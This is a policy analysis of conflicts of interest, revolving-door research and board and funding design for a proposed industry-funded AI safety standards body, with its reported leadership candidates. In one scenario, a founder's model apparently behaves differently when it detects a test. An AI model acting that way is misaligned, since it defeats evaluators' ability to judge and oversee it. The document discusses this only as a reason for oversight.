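Investments are the easiest conflicts to find, because they leave records. Krishnan's planned fund would hold shares in AI companies, Alphabet has put money into Friedberg's firm, and Prabhakar's present investments are not public. Candidates should list their own investments, their spouses' investments, and the holdings of any fund they have money in. The list should cover more than shares in the three founding companies, because a rival developer, a company that builds data centers, or a start-up that depends on one founder's model could also gain or lose a great deal from a SAFA decision.

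As a director of the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano has a duty to act in the foundation's interest, so he would have a conflict at SAFA even if he owned no shares. Rice's seat on C3 AI's board, if she still holds it, would be a milder conflict because SAFA would probably not examine that company's models.

Barnes has a conflict of interest because METR may want SAFA's approval as an auditor. METR is a non-profit, so approval would not make her rich, but its donations, reputation and access to unreleased models might come to depend on approval.

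The hope of a later job leaves no record, and it could affect anyone on the list. A chief executive who would like to work at Anthropic in three years has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic now. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that federal officials must stay out of certain decisions while they negotiate for a job. But the wish for a job usually comes well before the negotiation. SAFA cannot expect able people to have no ambitions, so it would have to limit the jobs they may take after leaving.

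### Choosing a remedy

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. It lets others watch for bias but leaves the interest in place, and it helps little if it comes late. The news site NOTUS reported that Matthew McMullan, the White House's liaison to the Senate, sold shares in the nuclear company Oklo at a large profit in October 2025. The White House did not post the sale on its website until February, after NOTUS had asked about it. An official said McMullan had followed all the ethics guidance. Disclosures can also omit important information. According to ProPublica, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, withheld the names of more than 50 former law clients, citing lawyers' confidentiality rules. SAFA could require its leaders to publish their investments before they start and every later trade within days. It could also turn down a candidate who is unable to name past clients.

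A sale removes a financial interest, provided that the seller fully gives up the asset. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, agreed to give up his stake in Cerberus, the private equity firm he co-founded, but he could do so by passing assets to trusts for his adult children. ProPublica notes that this is legal, though ethics experts think it defeats the purpose of the law. The Pentagon says Feinberg is in full compliance. SAFA could prevent this by not counting transfers to close family as sales.

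Investors in private companies often can't sell their shares quickly because there is no open market for them. Scott Kupor faced this problem when he left Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's old firm, to run the government's personnel office. Fortune (2025) reports that he agreed to resign as managing partner, gave up his managing role in 32 funds, and would forfeit any unvested share of future profits. He would remain a passive investor in 38 other funds. That may be good enough for someone who manages rules about federal employees, but at SAFA, the chief executive's decisions would still affect the value of passive stakes in a firm that invests heavily in AI.

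In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages a person's investments without telling them what the trustee buys or sells. This suits someone with ordinary listed shares but works badly for stakes in private companies, since the owner knows what went into the trust and the trustee may not find a buyer for years. It can't work for a fund manager, whose job is to choose the investments.

Recusal, or staying out of decisions in which one has a personal interest, works when the interest affects only a small part of the job. ProPublica describes how Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, stayed out of matters involving Lockheed Martin until he had sold his shares in it. The Pentagon deals with thousands of companies, so it could manage without him on one. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so an executive there could also stay out of matters involving any one of them. Thomas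 (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects an AI equivalent of FINRA to have perhaps a dozen members, and SAFA might open with three.

If SAFA's chief executive had to stay out of everything about Google, a deputy would handle one of the three founders. The deputy would also have to handle most rulings on the other two, because delaying OpenAI or Anthropic by a month would benefit Google. The chief executive could hardly help write the common standards either, since they would also apply to Google. A deputy whose raises depend on the chief executive would not be very independent, so the deputy would need to report directly to the board on those cases.

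Before an appointment, the people running the search could list the thirty or so decisions they expect SAFA to make in its first year and cross out those from which the candidate would have to be recused. If the remaining decisions would not justify a full-time salary, recusal is not enough, and the candidate must either give up the interest or turn down the job.

Some employers avoid that choice with a waiver, which lets someone take part despite a conflict. David Sacks worked on AI policy in the White House under waivers. He sold some technology holdings, including shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked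 rigorous, objective analysis. A waiver would be even harder to defend at SAFA if the founders granted it, because they could excuse a friendly candidate and refuse a strict one.

Organizations usually handle conflicts over later jobs with a waiting period. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends rules that would make evaluation a profession in its own right rather than a step towards a job at a frontier company. SAFA could forbid its leaders to work for, advise or invest in a developer for two years after they leave, and pay them part of their salary in the meantime. Two years at half pay would cost one year's salary, which is small compared with the damage from a chief executive who spends the final months in office looking for work. However, California courts rarely enforce promises not to take a job, so SAFA's lawyers would have to consider where to base the organization.

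Applied to the six people on the reported list, these remedies would look roughly like this:

| Candidate | Main conflict | Likely remedy | Would recusal be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | The AI fund he is reportedly raising | Give up the fund before starting | No; the fund's interests would touch most of the job |
| Arati Prabhakar | None known, but her investments are not public | Publish them and sell any in AI | Only for a small holding far from frontier AI |
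| Condoleezza Rice | C3 AI, if she is still a director | Leave the board and sell her shares | Perhaps for a part-time chair, but she would miss many decisions about Google |
| David Friedberg | Alphabet's investment in his firm | Leave the firm and sell his stake in it | No; Google is a founder and competes with the other two |
| Beth Barnes | Her leadership of METR | Leave METR and take no part in its approval for a few years | Partly; SAFA would lose her advice on auditors |
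| Paul Christiano | His seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Resign the seat | No; he could not judge OpenAI's models or, fairly, its rivals' |

None of these conflicts has to disqualify anyone permanently. A candidate who refuses the remedy, though, should not get the post.

### An illustration: what one decision could be worth to a fund manager

The reports about Krishnan's fund do not include its fees or holdings, so the following figures are an illustration based on common terms. A venture fund usually pays its manager a yearly fee of about 2% of the money investors have committed, plus carried interest, which is a share of about 20% of the profits.

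Suppose a $500 million fund owns $40 million of an AI company. SAFA makes a decision that favors the company, such as passing its new model, and the company's value rises by 25%.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the holding | 25% of $40 million | $10 million |
| Manager's share of the gain | 20% of $10 million | $2 million |
| Manager's yearly fee | 2% of $500 million | $10 million |

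If the fund's manager also ran SAFA, that one decision would be worth $2 million to the manager, or two years' pay for an engineer in Thomas's budget. An unfavorable decision could cost the manager about as much. The manager would have to wait for the $2 million, because a fund normally pays out profits only after it has sold investments and returned its investors' money. Losses on other companies could also wipe out the payment.

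The $10 million yearly fee would be paid whatever SAFA decided, and some of it would go on staff and rent. But it depends on investors who have put their money into AI, and the manager will want them to invest in the next fund too.

Recusal would remove the $2 million conflict over this company, but not the conflicts created by rules that apply to every developer. Suppose SAFA relaxes a testing rule for all of them and the whole $500 million portfolio rises by 5%. The gain would be $25 million, and the manager's share would be $5 million. A manager who led SAFA could avoid this conflict only by staying out of writing standards, which is SAFA's main purpose. Nobody, however honest, should lead SAFA and manage the portfolio at the same time.

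### The limits on former officials

Section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, which limits what people may do after they leave the federal government, would not stop Krishnan from working for SAFA. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws for Federal Personnel* describes its main restrictions as covering "representational" activities, meaning contacting the government for someone else to influence an official decision. Krishnan could hire SAFA's staff, write its standards and rule on Google's models without breaking these restrictions. But he might not be allowed to ask the White House for something on SAFA's behalf, and doing so could be a crime.

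Counting from June 30, 2026, around the time Krishnan left, the main limits would run as follows:

| Who must obey it | What it forbids | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Every former official | Representing anyone on a specific matter, involving particular parties, that the official worked on personally and substantially | Never |
| Every former official | Representing anyone on such a matter if it was under the official's responsibility in the last year of service | June 30, 2028 |
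| "Senior" officials | Trying to influence their former agency on any matter | June 30, 2027 |
| "Very senior" officials | The same, plus contacts with certain top officials in other agencies | June 30, 2028 |

If SAFA opened in January 2027, a senior official who left when Krishnan did would have about six months left on the one-year limit and 18 months left on the two-year limits. If it opened at the end of March, the official would have three months and 15 months left, respectively.

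For one year after leaving government, senior officials also may not aid or advise a foreign entity that wants to influence a US agency, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment*. This rule goes further than the other limits because it covers private advice. Under it, a former SAFA chief executive could discuss test methods with the UK's AI Security Institute but could not advise it on how to influence CAISI.

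Krishnan's tier depends on his pay and type of appointment, not on his influence in the White House. An ethics page from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lists the tests for a senior official, one of which is basic pay of at least 86.5% of the rate for Level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. That rate was $228,000 in 2026, so the threshold was $197,220. According to NOTUS's *Meet the Highest-Paid White House Staffers*, the highest salary in the White House Office that year was $197,200, so everyone there fell at least $20 short. Many earned far less; the staff list that the White House (2025) sent to Congress, for example, includes deputy assistants to the president on $155,000.

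That does not quite settle Krishnan's case, because the president can also make someone senior by appointing them to one of a small number of White House posts, whatever the salary. The Milken Institute biography also places him in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is separate from the White House Office and may have paid him on a different scale. A senior policy adviser is very unlikely to have been in the top tier, which is mostly for cabinet members and the president's closest aides. He is therefore probably either an ordinary former official, with no general cooling-off period, or a senior one whose period ends in June 2027. His appointment papers would show which, and SAFA should ask for them before it makes him an offer. It should also ask whether his continuing role as an outside adviser is a formal government appointment, because even a part-time one would bring other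 restrictions and could change these dates.

Either way, the one-year limit might matter less than it seems. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so even a senior White House official could negotiate with it straight away. The limit would be a problem if White House staff joined the meeting, which is quite possible now that CAISI's officials reportedly answer to them informally.

The permanent limit could be more awkward. If Krishnan helped to broker the May access agreements, as Constantin reports, he probably could not ask CAISI on SAFA's behalf to change them. Dividing work between the two bodies might require such a request. A colleague could make it, and Krishnan could advise the colleague in private. The limit would not stop him from discussing the AI Action Plan, because a general policy does not involve particular parties.

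Prabhakar's case is simpler. As director of the science office she held a Level II post, which put her in the very senior tier, but she left on January 20, 2025. Her two-year limit ends on January 20, 2027, about when SAFA might open.

### Who appoints and pays the leader

Whoever appoints and pays SAFA's leader will be best placed to enforce these rules, or to ignore them. At the moment that means the three companies. They could give up some of that control by first appointing an independent board and letting it choose the chief executive.

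FINRA's board, which hires its chief executive, has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas. An industry governor must have a current or recent association with a member firm. If all the industry governors voted together, they would need only two public governors to join them for a majority. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of their own and gradually move the board away from public priorities.

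FINRA can manage with a narrow majority partly because no brokerage has much financial power over it. Its budget is about $1.3 billion, or a little over $400,000 per member firm on average, though the largest firms pay far more than the smallest. By contrast, SAFA's founders might each provide a third of its money.

Thomas's proposals for an AI board are stricter in several ways. In April he wanted each member company to have its own seat. By July he preferred having the companies jointly elect industry representatives, so that no company could use its seat to push for rules that suited only itself. He accepted, though, that each founding company might need a seat at first. Independent board members would outnumber the industry representatives by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years. A new board member would need majority support from each group, and only the board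 could remove a member.

This arrangement should keep out both an industry loyalist and someone every developer distrusts. It could also favor people who have never said anything controversial, and William Webster's three weeks at the accounting board show that a good reputation guarantees little. The two-sided vote can't select the first independent members, because there are no independent members yet to vote. Thomas would have Congress name them or set up a selection committee from industry, government, civil society and politics. SAFA could form such a committee without a law, and it would be a good sign if the three companies did so before choosing a chief executive.

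Thomas values a private board as protection from the president, who has been able to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. SAFA would have that protection too, but its leader would need more protection from the founders.

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that developers commit several years of funding and promise access to their models, including unreleased ones, in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. They would also pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the safety specifications, and other institutions would carry out the evaluations. The article suggests pairing a research organization experienced in classified work, such as RAND, with a civil-rights group, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. It also proposes reserving seats for allied governments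 and public interest groups. SAFA could adopt all of this without Congress if enough outside donors came forward.

An endowment would go further. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an irrevocable endowment for an AI research institute, to separate the funder from the research. It argues that industry-funded bodies drift toward consensus and that government ones are politically fragile. If SAFA spent $50 million a year, enough for the fifty engineers in the earlier estimate, and drew 5% of its endowment annually, it would need $1 billion, or about $333 million from each founder. The companies could afford that, but they may not want to give up their financial control over SAFA permanently.

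A private appointment could cause legal trouble if Congress later gave SAFA government powers. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its officials enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. It is one side's argument, and it has little force against a voluntary body with no government powers. But if SAFA's standards became a condition of selling a model, as Hassabis originally wanted, a court might question whether three companies could choose the person who applied them.

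### A delayed model and a threat to stop paying

Suppose SAFA has a budget of $60 million, with $20 million from each founder. One founder is about to release its flagship model. SAFA's chief executive finds signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and withholds approval for 30 days while the staff investigate. The founder thinks the test is faulty and says it will stop paying unless SAFA approves the model within a week. The delay depends on the founder keeping its promise to wait for approval.

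In the weakest design, each founder has one seat on the board, pays annually and can vote to dismiss the chief executive at any time. A founder angry about a delay to its model needs only one ally to win that vote. Its rivals might enjoy the delay, but they have models of their own coming up and may prefer a less demanding chief executive. Even without a vote, the founder could stop paying, which would leave SAFA with $40 million, too little to pay fifty engineers at Thomas's rate. The chief executive would probably find a reason to approve the model early, and nobody outside would know about the threat.

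A board like FINRA's would make dismissal harder, but it would not replace the missing $20 million. The founder, unlike a brokerage in FINRA, could leave SAFA and carry on with its business the next day. Even independent board members might dismiss the chief executive to save SAFA. FINRA's board is therefore a useful model only if SAFA's funding is also secure.

The Council on Foreign Relations safeguards would help more here. Under a five-year agreement, the founder would have to openly break a contract to stop paying. SAFA could still spend years in court trying to recover the money, so it would be safer to collect several years' payments in advance and keep them in an account that the founders do not control. The founder could then threaten only to let the agreement lapse. That threat would grow more serious as the renewal date approached, so the chief executive's term should not end in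 the same year.

Thomas's levy on companies that sell computing power would remove the threat almost entirely if Congress ever passed it. Google would still have some influence over the budget, because it would pay the levy as a large cloud provider.

The contract should protect the chief executive personally. A fixed five-year term, a salary set in advance with no bonus that the founders control, and a severance payment already set aside would make it easier to say no. The board could dismiss the chief executive for dishonesty, an undisclosed conflict or repeated serious errors if a majority of the independent members agreed. It could not do so over a single decision while an appeal was under way.

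The founder might be right about the test, and a chief executive whom nobody can correct would be dangerous too. An outside panel of specialists could rerun the disputed test within ten days and publish its conclusion. If the panel found the test faulty, SAFA would approve the model and fix the test. If a chief executive repeatedly lost such appeals, the board would have good grounds to dismiss them.

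Formal rules might not withstand a determined funder. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, the company rehired him and changed the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) treats the episode as a test of how AI companies govern themselves. At SAFA, pressure from a funder could have the opposite effect and force out a chief executive whom the board wanted to keep.

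Publicity is the best defense SAFA could arrange without a law. If a founder threatened SAFA's funding over a pending decision, or released a model without approval, the charter could require SAFA to announce it within two days. The announcement would then not depend on the chief executive's courage, and the board could not bargain it away.

The founder would then look for a weakness in the chief executive. If the chief executive managed a fund with $40 million invested in a rival developer, the founder could say that the chief executive stood to profit from the delay they had ordered. The accusation might be unfair, but it would be true, and the board would struggle to defend even a correct decision.

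## Whether a regulator's background predicts its conduct

Economic research, mostly on finance and insurance, has found that regulators' past employers are a poor guide to how strictly they regulate. The job a regulator takes next is a better guide, but the evidence on it conflicts, and nobody knows at the time of appointment what that job will be. Collin Burns nevertheless lost the top job at CAISI over a past job at Anthropic. A similar objection could be raised to Friedberg, Barnes and Christiano, who are on the reported list for SAFA and each worked for one of SAFA's founders.

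### Four theories of the revolving door

One theory is that regulators go easy on companies that might later hire them. Sally McCarty, a former insurance commissioner, said many of her colleagues treated the post as "an audition for a better-paying job".

Hoping for a private-sector job can also make regulators tougher. In 1995 the economists Che and Salant each published a model in which regulators work harder because of that hope. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who know how the agency builds a strong case, and SEC lawyers can demonstrate that knowledge by building strong cases while they work there.

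A third possibility is that people bring useful knowledge from their previous jobs. A former engineer at an AI company may notice when a test result looks too good, and a former examiner may persuade a new employer to fix a problem before it becomes serious.

Finally, an employer may be paying for a person's contacts. If so, the person should become less valuable when those contacts leave office.

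More than one of these theories can be true of the same person. For example, a regulator could be strict with most companies but lenient with the one they hope to join.

### Securities lawyers and insurance commissioners

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. A journal published the study in 2015. About 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms by the time the researchers finished collecting data. The researchers used three signs of toughness: the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

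Lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages than the others in cases that involved damages, and did about the same on the other two measures, which were criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. The result was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile in how often the future employer did this work was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely.

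The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, which suggests that greater ability was not the whole explanation. They also found some signs of favoritism. Lawyers who went on to join the specialist firms were less inclined toward criminal proceedings if they were based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials. Damages were lower when the defense firms employed many former SEC lawyers.

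The study covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who quietly dropped a case. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". The study also leaves out the work of the SEC's leaders and the writing of its rules, which are closer to what SAFA's chief executive would do.

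State insurance commissioners are a better comparison. Each runs a regulator and has wide discretion over which insurers to examine and when. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) collected the job histories of all 271 people who held the post between 2000 and 2018, and found that 37% later worked in the insurance industry.

While in office, these industry-bound commissioners conducted about 9% fewer financial examinations a year than the others, or roughly three fewer in an average state. They were 14% less likely to examine an insurer ahead of the usual five-year schedule. Their examinations were 7% less likely to make an insurer correct its accounts, and 10% less likely when the insurer was large enough to be a plausible future employer. They also suspended the licenses of about a quarter fewer insurers, so they did not make up for weaker examinations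 with harsher punishments.

To test whether easygoing people are just more likely to join the industry, Tenekedjieva looked at 14 changes to state laws on what officials may do after leaving office, nearly all of which made the limits stricter. After the limits tightened, industry-bound commissioners increased their examinations relative to the others, and the gap in corrections at large insurers disappeared. If the commissioners had differed only in temperament, their behavior would not have changed with the law.

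The evidence on corrected accounts is statistically weaker than that on the number of examinations. Nobody knows the right number of examinations, so stricter commissioners may have conducted too many. But leniency probably did harm. Tenekedjieva estimates that during the 2008 financial crisis, insurers in states with industry-bound commissioners overstated their capital by up to 10%.

Hopes of a new job seem to make securities lawyers tougher but insurance commissioners gentler. One possible reason, which Tenekedjieva suggests, is that state regulators tend to be more lenient than federal ones. Another is that the two groups' next employers wanted different things. A firm that fights the SEC in court needs people with courtroom skill, but 54% of the commissioners whose later insurance jobs could be classified had jobs that relied on government connections, where goodwill is more useful.

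Both patterns can occur together. According to Tenekedjieva, Kempf (2020) found that credit-rating analysts who later left for jobs in finance were more accurate overall but more lenient toward their future employers. A SAFA chief executive could likewise be strict with Google and OpenAI but lenient with Anthropic, and a total for the whole year would hide the difference.

### Newer studies

In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (2024), Duchin and Wang studied the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Under heads who had moved between government and business, agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year, and the dollar value of those actions was 486% higher. These agencies also wrote more complicated rules, which could make their former heads more valuable to companies that needed help complying.

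The study sensibly compares each agency with itself under different heads, but a president who wants a crackdown may choose a different sort of person to lead the agency. A few very large penalties could also account for much of the 486%. The draft gives the number of regulators as roughly 500 in one place and 1,338 in another, so its exact figures need some caution.

Other research supports the suspicion that regulators who hope for private jobs are more lenient. According to Duchin and Wang, SEC lawyers filed more enforcement actions after limits on their next jobs became stricter. This is evidence against the idea that hoping for a private job makes them tougher. American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and other inventors cited those patents less often.

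*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC staff inconclusive. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarizes a newer argument that the revolving door covers different practices. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask which job a SAFA leader might want next rather than assume all ambition has the same effect.

### What employers gain from a former regulator

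*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. When a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. In the following quarter, its firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of the average level. Firms with former regulators were also more likely to have a chief risk officer. Firms that hired from an agency that did not regulate them showed no such changes.

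These results suggest that the firms were hiring for knowledge of how to manage risk. Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators had reduced fines or other enforcement in the two years before or after a hire, but they could count only public actions. By contrast, an early version of *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) found, according to Tenekedjieva's summary, that firms that hired former federal regulators paid less in fines but broke the rules more.

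Shive and Forster's sample included people who had worked at FINRA, the model for SAFA. Most effects were weaker for former staff of FINRA and other agencies that police markets than for former bank supervisors. Duchin and Wang also mention a study of the PCAOB, the accounting board that William Webster briefly chaired, which found that audit firms hired its former employees after receiving bad inspection reports. The firms may have wanted help with their problems, or friends at the board. Both studies look at people who had left a self-regulatory or similar private body, and neither examines how its chief executive or directors behaved while in charge.

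*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measured the value of contacts by following lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24% on average. The drop was immediate and lasting, and larger when the senator had been more powerful. The lobbyists still knew as much about Congress as before, so clients had evidently been paying for access. But most of the revenue remained, which suggests that skill or other contacts mattered too.

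Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a chief executive who started a five-year term in early 2027 would spend about three years of it dealing with a different administration. The founders should therefore be careful about choosing someone for their friendships in the White House.

### Past jobs and future jobs

An expected future job appears to be a greater concern than a past one. deHaan and colleagues knew the lawyer's earlier career in 195 lawyer-case pairings. In 141 of them, the lawyer had come to the SEC from a private law firm, and the results were no more lenient than in the rest. Older studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters, found that commissioners who came from the industry were more supportive of it. But political affiliation might explain that, because a commissioner's party is hard to separate from their career.

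Tenekedjieva controlled for past insurance jobs, so those jobs alone don't explain the leniency of commissioners who went on to join the industry. A past job in insurance was also only a weak guide to the next one. Of the 271 commissioners, 34% came from insurance, 37% went into it afterwards and 16% did both. About 47% of those who came from insurance therefore returned to it, while about 32% of the others went into it.

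A past job in insurance therefore raised the chance of a future one by about 15 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 9% reduction in examinations gives a difference of about 1.4%, or less than half an examination a year in an average state. This assumes that the past job had no effect of its own, but it shows how weakly employment history can predict a regulator's conduct.

By this reasoning, Friedberg's early job at Google is less worrying than Alphabet's money in his firm, and Krishnan's years at Andreessen Horowitz matter less than the fund he reportedly wants to raise. Political ambition is also a concern. The Revolving Door Project cites a 2007 study by Grace and Phillips, which found that insurance commissioners bound for industry were "mildly lenient" when setting rates. The effect was largest among commissioners who later sought higher political office, presumably because they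 wanted the industry's campaign support.

### How far the evidence applies to SAFA

Like SAFA's chief executive, insurance commissioners have discretion, and usually only one commissioner examines each insurer. But insurers must pay for their examinations and cannot refuse them, whereas SAFA's founders could refuse to submit a model or stop paying. The chief executive might therefore be lenient to keep the present job. The studies of SEC lawyers and insurance commissioners did not measure this pressure, which could easily be stronger than the hope of a job several years away.

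Having only three founders would also change the incentives. A commissioner who offends one insurer can still hope to work for another, but each SAFA founder would be both a funder and one of the few employers able to pay for the chief executive's expertise. A favor to one founder might annoy the other two, which offers some protection against favoritism. But a weak standard for everyone would please all three, so outsiders should watch the standards at least as closely as individual rulings.

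SAFA's leader would also gain less than an SEC lawyer from showing skill at enforcement. Law firms value tough SEC lawyers because the SEC can take their clients to court. If companies can ignore SAFA, they have little reason to pay someone who knows how to satisfy it. They would have more reason if large customers or insurers required SAFA's approval.

All these studies report averages across many people and decisions. A 9% difference in examinations would be too small to notice in one chief executive's first year, and candidates vary in honesty and stubbornness far more than is apparent from their résumés. It makes more sense to watch what the person does than to predict it from their background.

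### What to record in SAFA's first year

An outsider could keep a useful record with a spreadsheet and some patience. It should list each founder separately and include these items:

| Item | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings published | Findings against each developer, and how many of its models SAFA reviewed | SAFA may have settled serious problems in private |
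| Releases delayed | When the developer submitted the model, when it planned to release it and when it did | Companies often delay models for their own reasons |
| Members sanctioned | Each breach of the rules, the penalty and whether the company accepted it | There may be no serious breaches in the first year |
| Staff hired from the founders | Their former employer, and whether they now review its models | SAFA needs some people with this experience |
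| Staff lost to the founders | Their new employer, and the cases they handled in their last year | Some may have been on loan and due to return |

Some of this will be hard to interpret because the numbers are small. Suppose SAFA reviews four models from each of its three founding companies, and one model in five has a fault serious enough to publish. Even if SAFA catches and publishes every fault, there is a 41% chance that all four of a given company's models will pass, and about a 7% chance that all 12 will. A clean record for one company would therefore mean very little, but clean records for all three would be a reason to ask how hard the tests were.

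If SAFA published only its findings, outsiders could not see the cases it had dropped, which is the same problem the SEC study had. SAFA should publish a list of every review it opens, including those it closes without a finding. Outsiders could then compare its results with those of other testers. If the UK's AI Security Institute reported a serious fault in a model that SAFA had passed, that would be stronger evidence of how strict SAFA is than a dozen findings about missing paperwork.

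They should also note what SAFA does when it isn't required to act. The difference between industry-bound insurance commissioners and the others was larger for early examinations, which the commissioners chose to conduct. SAFA's equivalent would be retesting a model after its release or opening an inquiry because of a user's complaint.

Good conduct early in a regulator's tenure does not guarantee good conduct later. deHaan and colleagues cite research finding that credit-rating analysts who joined companies they had rated tended to be tough raters until their last year at the agency. If SAFA's chief executive leaves for one of the founders, someone should review every ruling on that company from the previous twelve months.

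## What the names say about SAFA's politics

Of the three former officials on the reported list, Krishnan worked for Trump, Prabhakar most recently for Biden, and Rice for George W. Bush. An outsider could conclude that SAFA's founders want the Trump administration's goodwill, that they want a body able to survive a change of government, or that they hope famous people will make up for SAFA's lack of legal power. The list could also mean very little, because people suggest names in meetings without a strategy.

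### Goodwill from the Trump administration

If the three companies did approach Krishnan, the obvious explanation is that they wanted to please the White House. That explanation assumes that the companies needed something from the administration, that Krishnan could help them get it, and that they approached him for that reason.

Federal pressure on AI developers shows the need. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how Trump warned developers not to slow down, citing the "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" that the government could use against them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, had also quietly opened an investigation into possible harm to consumers across the industry. It could also bring an antitrust case over SAFA's joint standards.

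It is less certain that Krishnan could help. He knew the officials and reportedly remained an outside adviser, but others had taken over much of AI policy before he left. The companies' motive is even less certain. They might have liked him because Meta would accept him, or because they had dealt with him over the May access agreements.

The best objection is that the founders had more direct ways to win Trump over and hardly needed a former adviser to speak for them. Amodei was due to have dinner with him at the White House on September 27, according to an Axios report cited in Geo News' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). Two days later the companies signed the White House accord, which approves regular meetings where they would set safety standards. Austin compares that approval to a soft antitrust waiver.

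But they could not have counted on the accord when the list leaked, and it gives them little security now. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, attended the signing and announced his investigation the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed him to a new task force that manages the government's relations with the same companies. As Austin points out, the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and threaten to prosecute the rest. SAFA would therefore continue to benefit from having an ally in the White House.

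That makes goodwill a persuasive explanation for approaching Krishnan, but goodwill does not explain why the group considered Prabhakar, a persistent critic of the administration, or Rice, who called on Trump to leave the 2016 race.

### A body that outlasts one president

The inclusion of Prabhakar and Rice makes more sense if the founders were thinking beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends. On this view, the founders drew up the list expecting that SAFA would need support from both parties, and that a leader or chair with the right background would protect it from the next government.

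The founders have good reason to expect trouble from a change of president. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and a Democratic successor might be just as quick to abandon anything that looked like Trump's arrangement with the industry.

There is much less evidence that the group balanced the list on purpose. If three former officials were each equally likely to come from either party, the list would include both parties three times out of four by chance. Only one person can be chief executive, and the only reported approach was to someone from the current administration. Hiring from the party in power would not be a bipartisan choice, even if the group also considered candidates from the other party.

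Prabhakar's name is some evidence about SAFA's politics, because anyone who proposed her must have known that the White House would dislike the choice and thought her worth discussing anyway. But the suggestion might have come from a single member of the working group. Better evidence would be a chair and a chief executive from different parties, or a first term that runs past the 2028 election.

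### Famous names in place of legal power

SAFA would depend on people believing its findings, so the founders might hope that a famous leader would give it the authority it lacks. Stan's phrase "well-known figures" suggests this, and Rice seems more likely to have been listed for her fame than for her knowledge of software testing.

A famous leader would get SAFA attention, but her fame wouldn't make companies comply. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that governing frontier AI takes standards, incentives for developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. A former secretary of state wouldn't provide any of these just by being well known. She could persuade a bank's chief executive to meet about buying only approved models, but the bank would still want to know whether the approval meant anything.

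A famous leader's one real power would be to resign. If Rice left SAFA and said publicly that Google had pressed her to hide a failed test, the story would lead the news and Google would have to answer it. A capable but unknown engineer could make the same accusation and get only a day's coverage in the technology press. The founders would have to take a famous leader's threat to resign seriously, if the leader could bear the consequences of carrying it out. This is a better argument for a well-known chief executive than prestige, but it favors someone with an independent reputation over someone with many friends in the industry.

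### A list of people the group already knew

The simplest explanation is that members of the working group wrote down people they knew who might be free, without any theory of American politics in mind. Krishnan was leaving government, and by mid-June Mullick (2026), in *Sriram Krishnan’s next move fuels AI speculation*, was discussing reports of a new role for him in AI policy. Prabhakar had negotiated with all three companies in 2023. Friedberg was an early Google employee, Barnes's organization tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Christiano has had close ties to both developers. Rice runs an institution at Stanford, a few miles from Google's headquarters.

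Leaks would then make the list look more political than it was. A source is more likely to remember hearing Condoleezza Rice's name than a former nuclear inspector's, and a reporter is more likely to print it. Suppose the group discussed 20 people, six of whom were well known in politics or AI. A story that named only those six would make the search look like one for celebrities, although the other 14 were obscure.

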